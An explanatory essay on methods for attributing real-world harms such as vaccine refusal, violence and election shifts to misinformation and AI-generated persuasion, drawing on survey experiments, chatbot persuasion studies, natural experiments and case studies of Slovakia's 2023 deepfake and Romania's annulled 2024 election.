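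The 46-fold ratio is easy to overinterpret. Facebook was already ranking flagged links lower in people's feeds, so 0.05 points is the harm that remained under moderation, and the harm could have been much larger without moderation. The data also cover only links. The Facebook logs from 2020 showed that most posts fact-checkers rate false don't link to anything, so flagged falsehoods may have caused a larger share of the harm on the platform as a whole. The unflagged stories also include accurate articles with misleading headlines, which count as misinformation under some definitions.

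### What the multiplication assumes

Survey participants read what they are shown because they know that questions are coming, whereas Facebook users may scroll past. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. If the same percentages applied to the vaccine links, the 2.28-point fall would be 0.3 points at the median, with a range of 0.02 to 1.4. This is only a rough guide, because the experts were judging video advertisements rather than headlines. The ratio between the totals for flagged and unflagged links is more reliable than either total, because a discount that applies equally to both cancels out.

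The sum also counts every view equally, whether it is someone's first or fiftieth. Suppose a post leads 1.5% of the people who see it to refuse a vaccine. The formula predicts 1.5 refusals whether a hundred people see one such post each or one person sees a hundred, although one person can refuse only once. Since a small minority sees most false content, simple addition probably overstates its total effect. It could instead understate the effect if a claim becomes more believable each time someone sees it.

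Allen, Watts and Rand also asked people about their vaccination intentions right after showing them a headline. If someone's doubts fade after a month, the headline may only have delayed their vaccination, though a delay can still matter in an epidemic.

Finally, people don't always act on their intentions. A fall of 2.3 percentage points in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, yet the researchers' exploratory estimate is that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the sceptical links. That estimate implies that a little over half of the changed intentions became changed behavior, but nobody observed the missing vaccinations.

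### AI-generated arguments and human ones

AI can add to an outcome both by getting content more views and by making each view more persuasive. Suppose AI-generated posts get ten million views and change the minds of 1.2% of viewers, while human-made posts would have got six million views and changed the minds of 1%. AI then accounts for 60,000 of the 120,000 changed minds. The two percentages have to come from experiments that compare AI-generated content with human-made content.

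Early experiments used models that are weak by current standards. Goldstein and colleagues' 2024 study of AI-written propaganda, for example, used one based on GPT-3. According to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), this and other studies showed that language models can shift political attitudes but didn't compare the models with real campaign advertisements.

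Much of the later work studies conversations with AI. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. If that holds outside surveys, targeting adds little to AI's effect unless it also helps a message reach more of the right people.

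In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. With newer models, Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The newer chatbots also wrote about twice as much per conversation, so better reasoning may not fully explain the improvement. Neither result isolates the effect of AI, because a chat differs from a video in format as well as authorship.

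A fairer test has people and models persuade through the same chat interface. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on British policy issues and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the effects on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
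|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A propagandist with enough staff and prepared text might therefore match a chatbot in one conversation, but could hardly afford the staff for a million.

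### When the claims are false

Accuracy made little difference in these debates. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing when a persuader made things up.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version was about as persuasive as this one in both directions. Instructing the model to use only accurate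 arguments cut the rise to about 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory.

The difference in topics explains why this seems inconsistent with the finding that accuracy barely matters. A persuader can argue either side of a tax or housing policy using only true facts, because there are plenty on both sides, but a model defending the claim that the moon landing was a hoax soon runs out of true facts to use.

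Costello's team also found that when a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, belief fell to below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and addressed each claim, which few people get after reading a false post. The team also asked some participants to draft social media posts. Several of the newer models raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points, but none produced a statistically significant rise in the share of people who would publicly post in its favour. If actual posting follows the same pattern, such conversations may change private beliefs without spreading the claims much further.

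Participants had chosen theories they were undecided about, so their beliefs could become stronger or weaker. The results provide little evidence about committed believers or firm sceptics.

A meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, covers AI-generated misinformation more broadly. It combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. In more recent studies, people rate AI-generated text as more accurate and credible than they did in earlier ones, while scepticism about deepfakes and other visual fakes has grown. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* concludes that text is now the more immediate and persuasive danger. This conclusion goes beyond the data, because people can find a text credible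 without acting on it. A fake picture that few people believe could also do more harm than a convincing paragraph if far more people see it.

### How long the effects last

The persuasive effect of chatbots fades, though not completely. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline, from about 13 points to about 5, for both the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher.

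The longest follow-up comes from the contest between models and human persuaders, where Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero.

An attribution therefore has to account for when people saw the content. A persuasive conversation on the eve of a vote could have almost its full effect, while one held the previous winter would have lost most of its effect by then. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but these studies mainly tested single chats.

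### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measure attitudes, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether British participants would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a model that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

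The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence, because with so few data points the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signatures the least of the eight strategies tested (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies raised them the most (23.7 points).

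One likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An investigator therefore can't estimate a change in behavior by multiplying the change in attitude by a standard fraction. A study that finds no change in opinion may also have missed an effect on turnout or protest among people who already agreed.

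Signing a petition is also much easier than changing a vote or refusing a vaccine. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could donate from a £1 bonus. The models raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

### Why the electorate moves less

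Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported in 2020 that political advertisements had small effects across 59 randomized experiments, regardless of the message, the sender or the audience.

Chatbot experiments tend to test opinions that are open to change. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) chose their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, the debaters in the 2026 contest picked topics they expected to argue well, and Costello's participants were undecided by design. A voter's choice between two well-known candidates is usually firmer. Still, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots could shift preferences between candidates in experiments covering three elections. But as Chen and colleagues point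 out, the comparison of these shifts with the effects of political advertisements had to rely on figures from earlier studies, which had different participants and settings.

The larger obstacle is getting people to talk to the chatbot at all. In 2025 Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with one. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. The immediate effect of about 13 points shrinks as follows:

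1. After a month, about 5 points remain.
2. Only 0.9% of the people who see the advertisement have a conversation.
3. The average change among everyone who sees it is therefore about 0.04 points (5 × 0.009).

By this estimate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, and only if everyone who changed their mind about college tuition for immigrants also changed their vote.

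The same researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote and video advertisements about $100. This ranking depends on how much they discounted each survey result. They counted 1% of the video's survey effect, the experts' lowest estimate, and all of the chatbot's. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per vote.

These calculations describe a campaign that has to find its own audience. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them to discuss politics. A company or an intruder that made such a chatbot favour one candidate would largely avoid the difficulty of recruiting people. If a fifth of voters asked the chatbot about an election and one in a hundred of those switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin between the two would move by 0.4 percentage points, more than Trump's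 margin in Michigan in 2016. To tell whether something like this had happened, investigators would need records of the conversations and some idea of where those voters would otherwise have looked for information.

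## Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, chance or an outside event, rather than a researcher, determines which communities get the content, and researchers compare them with communities that don't. This method measures real outcomes, such as attacks or deaths, in whole communities. It therefore relies less than scaling up a survey result does on guesses about how closely people pay attention and how fast effects fade. It can also detect effects that pass between neighbours, which most field experiments miss.

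In exchange, researchers have to assume that the event was unrelated to other causes of the outcome. They can look for signs that this assumption is false, but they can't prove it. Each of the four designs below makes a different version of the assumption, and all the examples concern human-made content from before generative AI.

### Hills that blocked a radio signal

In 1994, extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government organized the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the Tutsis' extermination. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages by their reception of the station, since hills blocked the signal to some villages but not to others nearby. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been misleading, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been more likely to tune in.

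RTLM's founders may have put their two transmitters where they expected support. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore adjusted for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter. He also compared villages only within the same commune, a small administrative district. The key assumption is that, after these adjustments, a hill between a village and the transmitter affected violence only by blocking RTLM.

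The outcome, measured in 1,065 villages, was the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. Full reception raised this number by an estimated 62–69% compared with no reception. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the station. This attributable fraction applies to participants, not deaths.

Two checks support the result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a less extreme station, did not predict violence, so general access to radio is an unlikely explanation. A later household survey found higher mortality in villages with better RTLM reception, which suggests that the pattern isn't due only to how local courts prosecuted people.

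Much of the effect spread between villages. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 6,000 militia members joined because of RTLM reception in their own village and 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that this happened because the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

The main objection is that nobody knows who listened. On average, only 34% of households in a commune owned a radio. FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence* introduces an article by the same author, in the journal *Civil Wars*, that questions whether the broadcasts led listeners to take part in the violence at all. Measuring reception rather than listening doesn't by itself bias the estimated effect of reception. But if hardly anyone in the covered villages listened, the broadcasts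 can't explain the extra violence there, and those villages must have differed from the others in some other way that does.

The political scientist Scott Straus objects on different grounds, that the messages mattered only as part of a wider campaign of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* considers this plausible and notes that an estimate of the station's local average effect cannot disprove it. The 10% figure comes from a country whose government was already organizing the killing, so it is weak evidence of what the same broadcasts would do in peacetime.

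### Two hosts on one network

In early 2020, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* were the two most popular opinion programmes on American cable television. They aired back to back on Fox News and had similar content until January, when Tucker Carlson began warning about COVID-19. Sean Hannity largely ignored or played down the virus through February and early March.

*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) used an instrumental variable to study the consequences. Such a variable changes people's exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. As with the payments for leaving Facebook, dividing the variable's effect on the outcome by its effect on exposure gives the effect of exposure.

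Their instrument relies on viewing habits. In some areas, many people have the television on when *Hannity* happens to be showing. If Fox News is also popular there, more of them will end up watching *Hannity*. For each area, the researchers multiplied two numbers:

1. The share of households watching television during *Hannity*, leaving out those watching Fox News.
2. Fox News's share of the audience at times when neither programme was on.

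They also adjusted for each number separately, so an area affects the result only through the combination of the two, not just because its residents watch a lot of television or like Fox News.

A one-standard-deviation increase in *Hannity*'s audience relative to Carlson's led to an estimated 26% more COVID-19 deaths by March 28 and 38% more by April 4. A simpler regression, which adjusts for county characteristics but doesn't use the instrument, gives only 4% for March 28. Bursztyn and colleagues consider the simpler estimates a plausible lower bound. They suggest that errors in the audience data shrink those estimates, and that the instrument changes viewing most in counties with older residents, where the virus was more dangerous. The two methods still differ sixfold, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

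The timing of the effects fits the explanation better than their size does. The gap between the programmes' coverage was widest in mid-February. The gap in viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths another two weeks later.

The weak point is the assumption that the instrument works only through these two programmes. Someone who turns on the television for *Hannity* may leave it on for the next show, so the instrument may also change exposure to other hosts. The researchers address this with a second analysis that allows for changes in viewing across Fox News's evening schedule.

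The estimate is also only a comparison between the two shows. More deaths where *Hannity* was more popular could mean that Hannity delayed precautions, that Carlson sped them up, or both. In a survey of 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or older, *Hannity* viewers reported changing their behaviour four to five days later than viewers of other Fox shows, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many fewer people would have died if *Hannity* had been off the air.

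### Facebook and internet outages

An outage briefly removes a source of content, usually for reasons unrelated to politics. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, used outages to study 3,335 attacks and other incidents against refugees in Germany from January 2015 to early 2017. They measured online hostility by the weekly number of posts mentioning refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, and local exposure by the share of each municipality's residents who were active on that page.

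In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in municipalities with more AfD Facebook users. When a municipality had one standard deviation more AfD users than another, its increase in attacks between a week with few posts and a week with many was larger by about 35% of the average attack rate. The link between posts and attacks disappeared when Facebook failed across Germany or a local internet connection failed, which suggests that local extremism alone doesn't explain it.

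The key assumption is that internet outages affect attacks only by cutting people off from social media. Müller and Schwarz found that local activity on the AfD's Facebook page did fall during outages, so people didn't fully compensate by using their phones. They found the same pattern when they measured local Facebook use by activity on Nutella's page, which has no obvious link to far-right politics.

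The evidence from outages is limited despite the large dataset. The study covers 4,466 municipalities for 111 weeks, or nearly 496,000 municipality-weeks, but only 313 of those had a severe internet outage. At the average attack rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two attacks, so the result depends on the absence of very few attacks unless outages were concentrated in places with far more attacks than usual. The eight nationwide Facebook outages affected many more people, but eight weeks is a small sample, and other news in those weeks could have influenced the result.

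Outages also stop people from organizing. If attackers used Facebook to agree on a time and place, an outage could prevent an attack without changing anyone's view of refugees. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media helps to spread hatred that has other sources, not that it creates such crimes "out of thin air". The journal version, *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), adds that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports, which is consistent with an echo chamber.

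### A newspaper boycott

On April 15, 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. *The Sun*, then Britain's most popular tabloid, falsely blamed the fans and claimed that some had robbed the dead. People across Merseyside, the county that includes Liverpool, stopped buying the paper, and the boycott continues. *The Sun* also campaigned against the European Union for decades, but that wasn't the reason for the boycott.

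*Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (Foos and Bischof, 2022) analyzed this natural experiment with a difference-in-differences design. The design makes the same comparison as a panel study, but between places. It subtracts the change in the rest of northern England from the change in Merseyside.

The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the boycott, opinion in Merseyside would have changed as it did elsewhere in the north. The two areas followed similar trends before 1989. Afterwards, support for leaving the EU fell by an estimated 11 percentage points in Merseyside relative to the rest of the north (95% interval about 5 to 18). Other versions of the analysis give falls of 7 to 17 points. The surveys end in 2004, but in the 2016 referendum Merseyside's vote to leave was still 8–9 points lower than the pattern elsewhere would predict.

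The 11-point fall is surprisingly large given how many people stopped reading *The Sun*. Self-reported readership in Merseyside also fell by 11 points, from 18% to 7%, so if the boycott worked only by changing the minds of former readers, nearly all of them would have had to stop wanting to leave the EU. Some of the effect may have reached people who never read the paper, through conversations with those who did. The survey may also have missed occasional readers, and part of the fall could have had other causes.

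With only one affected region, any other change peculiar to Merseyside could be mistaken for an effect of the boycott. Foos and Bischof consider several. Merseyside received extra EU funding, but only from 1994, after most of the fall. Its industrial decline was worst in the 1970s and early 1980s. The result also holds when they match respondents on party loyalty. The disaster itself is harder to rule out, since anger at the police and the government could have changed people's politics even without a boycott. The fall was greatest among unskilled and semi-skilled workers, who had been most likely to read *The Sun*. This supports the newspaper explanation, but the disaster may have affected the same communities most.

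### Why these effects are larger

Effects of this size are rare in panel studies and field experiments. One reason is that exposure in those studies is often shorter and less intense. Foos and Bischof cite an experiment that gave people newspaper subscriptions and found no effect on their opinions about the Iraq war. The experiment was much shorter than the boycott, and most Americans already had firm views on the war. *Sun* readers, by contrast, saw one-sided coverage of an issue that few people had thought much about, in a paper that many bought for the sport and celebrity news. Between 1996 and 2016, 80% of a sample of the *Sun*'s editorials about the EU were Eurosceptic, compared with 6% in its rival, the *Daily Mirror*.

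The audience's trust in the source also matters. Bursztyn and colleagues asked Fox News viewers to pick a clip that would help them answer a factual question, such as how many COVID-19 cases there had been on a certain date. Three-quarters chose an opinion programme over straight news, and raising the prize for a correct answer from $10 to $100 made no difference. Rwandans regarded RTLM as more credible than Radio Rwanda. RTLM also accurately told them that the new government would not punish people for killing Tutsis and might treat those who refused as enemies. Anonymous posts on social media rarely have the authority that these broadcasters had.

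The outcomes also behave differently from opinions. Attacks on refugees are so rare that a few hundred people acting differently could raise the national rate substantially while average opinion stayed the same. If infections double every four days, a community that takes precautions four days late will start with twice as many cases as it would have had on time.

Exposing a whole community also produces effects that an experiment on scattered individuals can't detect, as the recruitment of militia members in Rwanda shows.

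Some of the difference probably comes from selective publication. Researchers look for dramatic events, and a study of an outage that changed nothing is hard to publish. Suppose that a rumour raises vaccine refusal by 2 percentage points, and that a study's standard error is also 2 points. An increase is statistically significant only if the estimate is above 3.9 points, which is almost twice the true effect. If journals publish only significant results, every increase they report will be at least that large.

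### The effect of a medium and the effect of its falsehoods

None of the four studies isolates false content. The table shows what differed between the places they compared.

| Case | What differed | Length of exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Reception of a radio station | About a year | Prosecutions for violence |
| United States | Relative audience of two programmes | About two months | COVID-19 deaths |
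| Germany | Access to Facebook or the internet | Weeks | Attacks on refugees |
| Merseyside | Readership of a newspaper | 15 years, to the last survey | Support for leaving the EU |

RTLM broadcast lies about Tutsi plots, but also threats, orders and news. *The Sun* invented stories about EU rules, including a supposed ban on bendy bananas, but most of its hostility was opinion. The posts in the German study expressed hatred, whether or not they made false claims.

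To attribute an outcome to falsehoods, a researcher would need an event that removed the false items and left the rest of the medium in place. The Fox News study comes closest, because it compares two programmes on one network and so controls for much of what they have in common. Its first draft was called *Misinformation During a Pandemic*. The later title, *Opinions as Facts*, is more accurate, since the study compared whole narratives about the virus rather than particular false statements.

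### Natural experiments on AI-generated content

The same problem applies to AI-generated content, and an investigator also has to separate the effect of the content from the effect of using AI to make it. A 2025 study by Morgan Wack and colleagues examined the effect of using AI at DC Weekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when they began using a language model to rewrite them. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and Americans in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

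This is one of the few real-world cases where researchers can compare a propagandist's output with and without AI. But the operators chose when to adopt it, and they may have been planning to expand anyway. The war in Gaza began the following month, which would have changed the range of subjects on almost any news site. Without a similar site that did not adopt AI, the study can't separate the effect of AI from these other causes.

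The findings also cover production and persuasiveness, but not effects on the public. If a site doubles its output but keeps the same audience, each article gets half as many readers and total exposure stays the same. To estimate an effect on an election, an investigator would need figures for the site's readership.

Outcomes appear much faster in financial markets. On May 22, 2023, a fake, apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter with the help of a verified account posing as Bloomberg News. CNN reported that the S&P 500 went from 0.02% up on the day to 0.15% down between 10:06 and 10:09 a.m., and was positive again by 10:11.

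Economists analyse such moments with an event study, which compares the return in a short window with the return they would otherwise expect:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return over three minutes is almost zero, so the abnormal return was about −0.17%. If the index typically moves by 1% in a day, and its movements from minute to minute are independent, a three-minute fall of at least 0.17% should happen about three times on an ordinary trading day. The evidence that the picture caused the dip is therefore the timing and the quick recovery, more than the size of the fall. The picture probably did cause it, but an old photograph of a real explosion, posted by the same fake Bloomberg account, might have had the same effect. In that case, AI contributed little.

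An event study works here because the market produces a new price every second and can recover within minutes. The method is harder to use with opinion polls, which come out days apart, or with an election, which produces one result.

Researchers can also closely track changes in language. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues used about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts to test whether words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", had entered human speech. Written texts already show an excess of such words, but a chatbot may have written those texts, whereas the words in unscripted speech have to come from a person.

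The researchers used synthetic controls. This method builds a comparison for one affected unit out of several unaffected ones, weighted so that the mixture matches the affected unit before the event:

estimated frequency without ChatGPT = w₁ × (frequency of word 1) + w₂ × (frequency of word 2) + …

Suppose that before ChatGPT's release, the frequency of "delve" closely followed a weighted average of the frequencies of two other words. If "delve" then rises well above that average, the gap is the estimated effect. Yakura and colleagues found abrupt rises of this kind after the release.

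The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words. If "explore" is one of them and speakers now say "delve" instead, the decline of "explore" will make the gap too large. Some of the academic speakers may also have been reading from AI-written notes, though this is less likely in conversational podcasts. The study is still good evidence that AI text can change how people talk, possibly including people who never use a chatbot, but it doesn't show that AI text changes what people believe.

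### The missing comparison group

Yakura's team compared words with other words partly because they had no good control group of people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world on the same day, and Parikh and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

The panel model, applied to places instead of people, shows why this is a problem:

Y_it = a_i + g_t + δD_it + e_it

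Here D_it is 0 before AI arrives in place *i* and 1 afterwards, δ is AI's effect, and g_t is the term for whatever shifts every place equally. If AI arrives everywhere at once, D_it changes from 0 to 1 on the same date in every place, exactly like a change in g_t. No amount of data can then separate δ from the effects of everything else that began at about the same time. For example, Elon Musk bought Twitter a month before ChatGPT's release and quickly cut its moderation staff, so a worldwide rise in false posts the next year could have come from ChatGPT or from the staff cuts.

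Researchers can compare places where people use AI a lot with places where they use it little, as Müller and Schwarz did with Facebook. But heavy and light users differ in many other ways. In the American survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Education is also related to voting and vaccination, and trends in both may differ between the two groups for reasons unrelated to AI. Light users also see AI-generated posts, so the comparison misses part of the effect.

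National bans create a clearer contrast. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Outages are shorter than bans but more frequent. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading volume fell when ChatGPT was down.

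These studies measure the effects of using a chatbot, and their designs don't transfer easily to AI-generated misinformation. A ban stops people in one country from using a tool, but they can still see posts that foreigners make with it. An outage keeps people from making new content with the tool, but existing fake videos keep circulating, and a propagandist can switch to another company's model.

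Parikh and colleagues suggest treating policy changes, such as a new law or a change in a platform's safety filters, as natural experiments. If a company stopped its image generator from depicting politicians in one country but not in a similar neighboring country, researchers could compare how many fake pictures of politicians people in each country see before and after the change. The comparison would fail if the company had acted because fake pictures were already increasing in the first country, since the two countries' trends would not have been parallel. It would also miss any effect that crossed the border.

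Even a good estimate may go out of date quickly. Parikh and colleagues point out that chatbots adapt to each user and change with every update, so two people who use the same product don't receive the same treatment. An effect measured during a 2023 ban applies to the models of 2023 and may not hold for later ones.

AI companies could create the missing comparison group by releasing a new video generator to different regions on different dates, in random order, and publishing the schedule. Researchers could then compare regions that had the generator with regions still waiting for it. Videos would spread into the waiting regions, so the comparison would probably understate the full effect. But it could show whether local access increased the number of fake videos about local candidates, since those mostly circulate within the region.

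## Case studies of elections and influence campaigns

In most disputed elections, voters were not randomly assigned to see AI-generated content, and there is no usable comparison group. If a fake recording reaches a whole country two days before a vote, for example, there is no unexposed group of voters and no second vote to compare. Investigators must work from the details of the case, such as who posted what, when opinion moved, and how politicians and officials reacted. Political scientists call the systematic version of this process tracing.

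### Process tracing

Researchers using process tracing break a causal story into steps, work out what trace each step would have left, and look for those traces. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave the main tests the names most researchers still use. A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the story is true. Failing it nearly eliminates the story, but passing it proves little. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the story were true. Such evidence nearly proves the story, but many true stories leave none, so not finding it means little.

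The difference comes from how likely the evidence is in each case:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the story is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a fake recording cost a party first place. The table uses invented probabilities to show how two tests would change that figure.

| Evidence sought | Chance if story is true | Chance if story is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
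|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many voters heard the recording before voting (hoop test) | 99% | 50% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Supporters who heard it deserted the party, while similar supporters who didn't hear it stayed (smoking gun) | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

The third column accounts for rival explanations. If an unpopular leader would have produced the same fall in the party's vote, the fall was about equally likely whether or not the recording had an effect, so it isn't evidence either way. More than one explanation can also be true. The leader and the recording may both have lost the party votes, so showing that one mattered doesn't rule out the other.

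Process tracing works best when a few people made the decision and left minutes, messages or a written ruling, and much less well when millions of people voted by secret ballot.

### Slovakia's fake recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, an audio clip spread on Facebook, Telegram and other services. In it, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said the clip was fake, and experts consulted by the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The clip appeared during the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak law bans campaigning, which made it harder for the party and the media to respond. Robert Fico's party, Smer, came first, and commentators in several countries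 said a deepfake might have decided the election.

There is strong evidence that the clip was false and good evidence that AI produced it, though a skilled impersonator is harder to rule out with audio than with video. The clip also passes the simplest hoop test, since it circulated widely before the polls opened.

Smer received 681,017 votes and Progressive Slovakia 533,136, a gap of about 148,000. If the recording kept Progressive Slovakia out of first place by moving its voters to Smer, it must have moved at least 74,000 of them, or 12% of the people who would otherwise have voted for the party. If it only made them stay at home, it must have kept 148,000 away, or 22%. Those would be very large effects for one clip that both supposed speakers denied, even if every Progressive Slovakia supporter had heard it. The recording could also have brought out extra Smer voters, but that alone would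 have required about 148,000 of them.

The polls don't show that the clip changed the result, although some accounts treat them as evidence that it did. Polls before the vote had Smer and Progressive Slovakia close together, so Smer's modest lead needs no special explanation. The exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, which made the result look like a late reversal. But the people in those polls had voted after the clip appeared, so any votes it changed should have shown up there too. The gap between the exit polls and the count is evidence about which voters answered the pollsters.

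The party that finished first would not necessarily have governed. Smer formed a government with two other parties, one of which, Hlas, had been founded by former Smer politicians. If Progressive Slovakia had narrowly come first, Hlas could still have chosen Smer. Without Hlas, Progressive Slovakia and its three most likely partners had 71 of the 150 seats, five short of a majority, and shifting five seats would have taken roughly 80,000 voters switching sides. An investigator who asks whether the clip "changed the election" has to specify whether that means changing which party came first or which parties governed.

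In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue that attention to the clip has obscured better explanations, including Slovaks' low trust in institutions and the politicians who had spread false and pro-Russian claims for years. Some politicians also helped spread the clip. This makes it unlikely that the recording was decisive, but it doesn't rule out an effect. The clearest evidence would be a survey that recorded people's voting intentions before September 28 and asked the same people afterwards whether they had heard the clip and how they voted. No such survey is publicly known, and nobody can collect the earlier answers now.

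What AI itself contributed is a separate question. Anyone with a microphone and a good mimic could have made the same accusation of vote-buying at the same time. Voice cloning provided a passable imitation of two particular people cheaply and at short notice.

### Romania's annulled vote

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had put in single digits a few weeks earlier, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, and on December 2 it confirmed the result. Two days later the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign on TikTok. On December 6, two days before the run-off and after voting had begun abroad, the court annulled the whole election.

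Three claims became mixed together in the discussion of this case, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The best-supported claim is that Georgescu benefited from a coordinated, undeclared campaign. According to the domestic intelligence service, about 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted him. It is less clear who was behind the campaign. The documents described methods typical of a state and separately discussed Russian operations, but included little evidence that would let an outsider connect the two. In December 2024 the investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition with its own candidate. The party denied trying to help Georgescu.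 If the report is right, some of the activity that looked like foreign interference had a domestic and partly accidental origin.

The claim that AI played a part in Romania's election has much weaker support. The judges referred to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but their ruling identified no particular fake video, recording or article. Coordinated accounts, paid influencers and a recommendation algorithm can explain nearly everything in the declassified documents. Such an algorithm is a kind of AI, but the videos it recommends needn't be AI-generated. Romania is therefore a poor example of an election affected by AI-generated content, though people often cite it as one.

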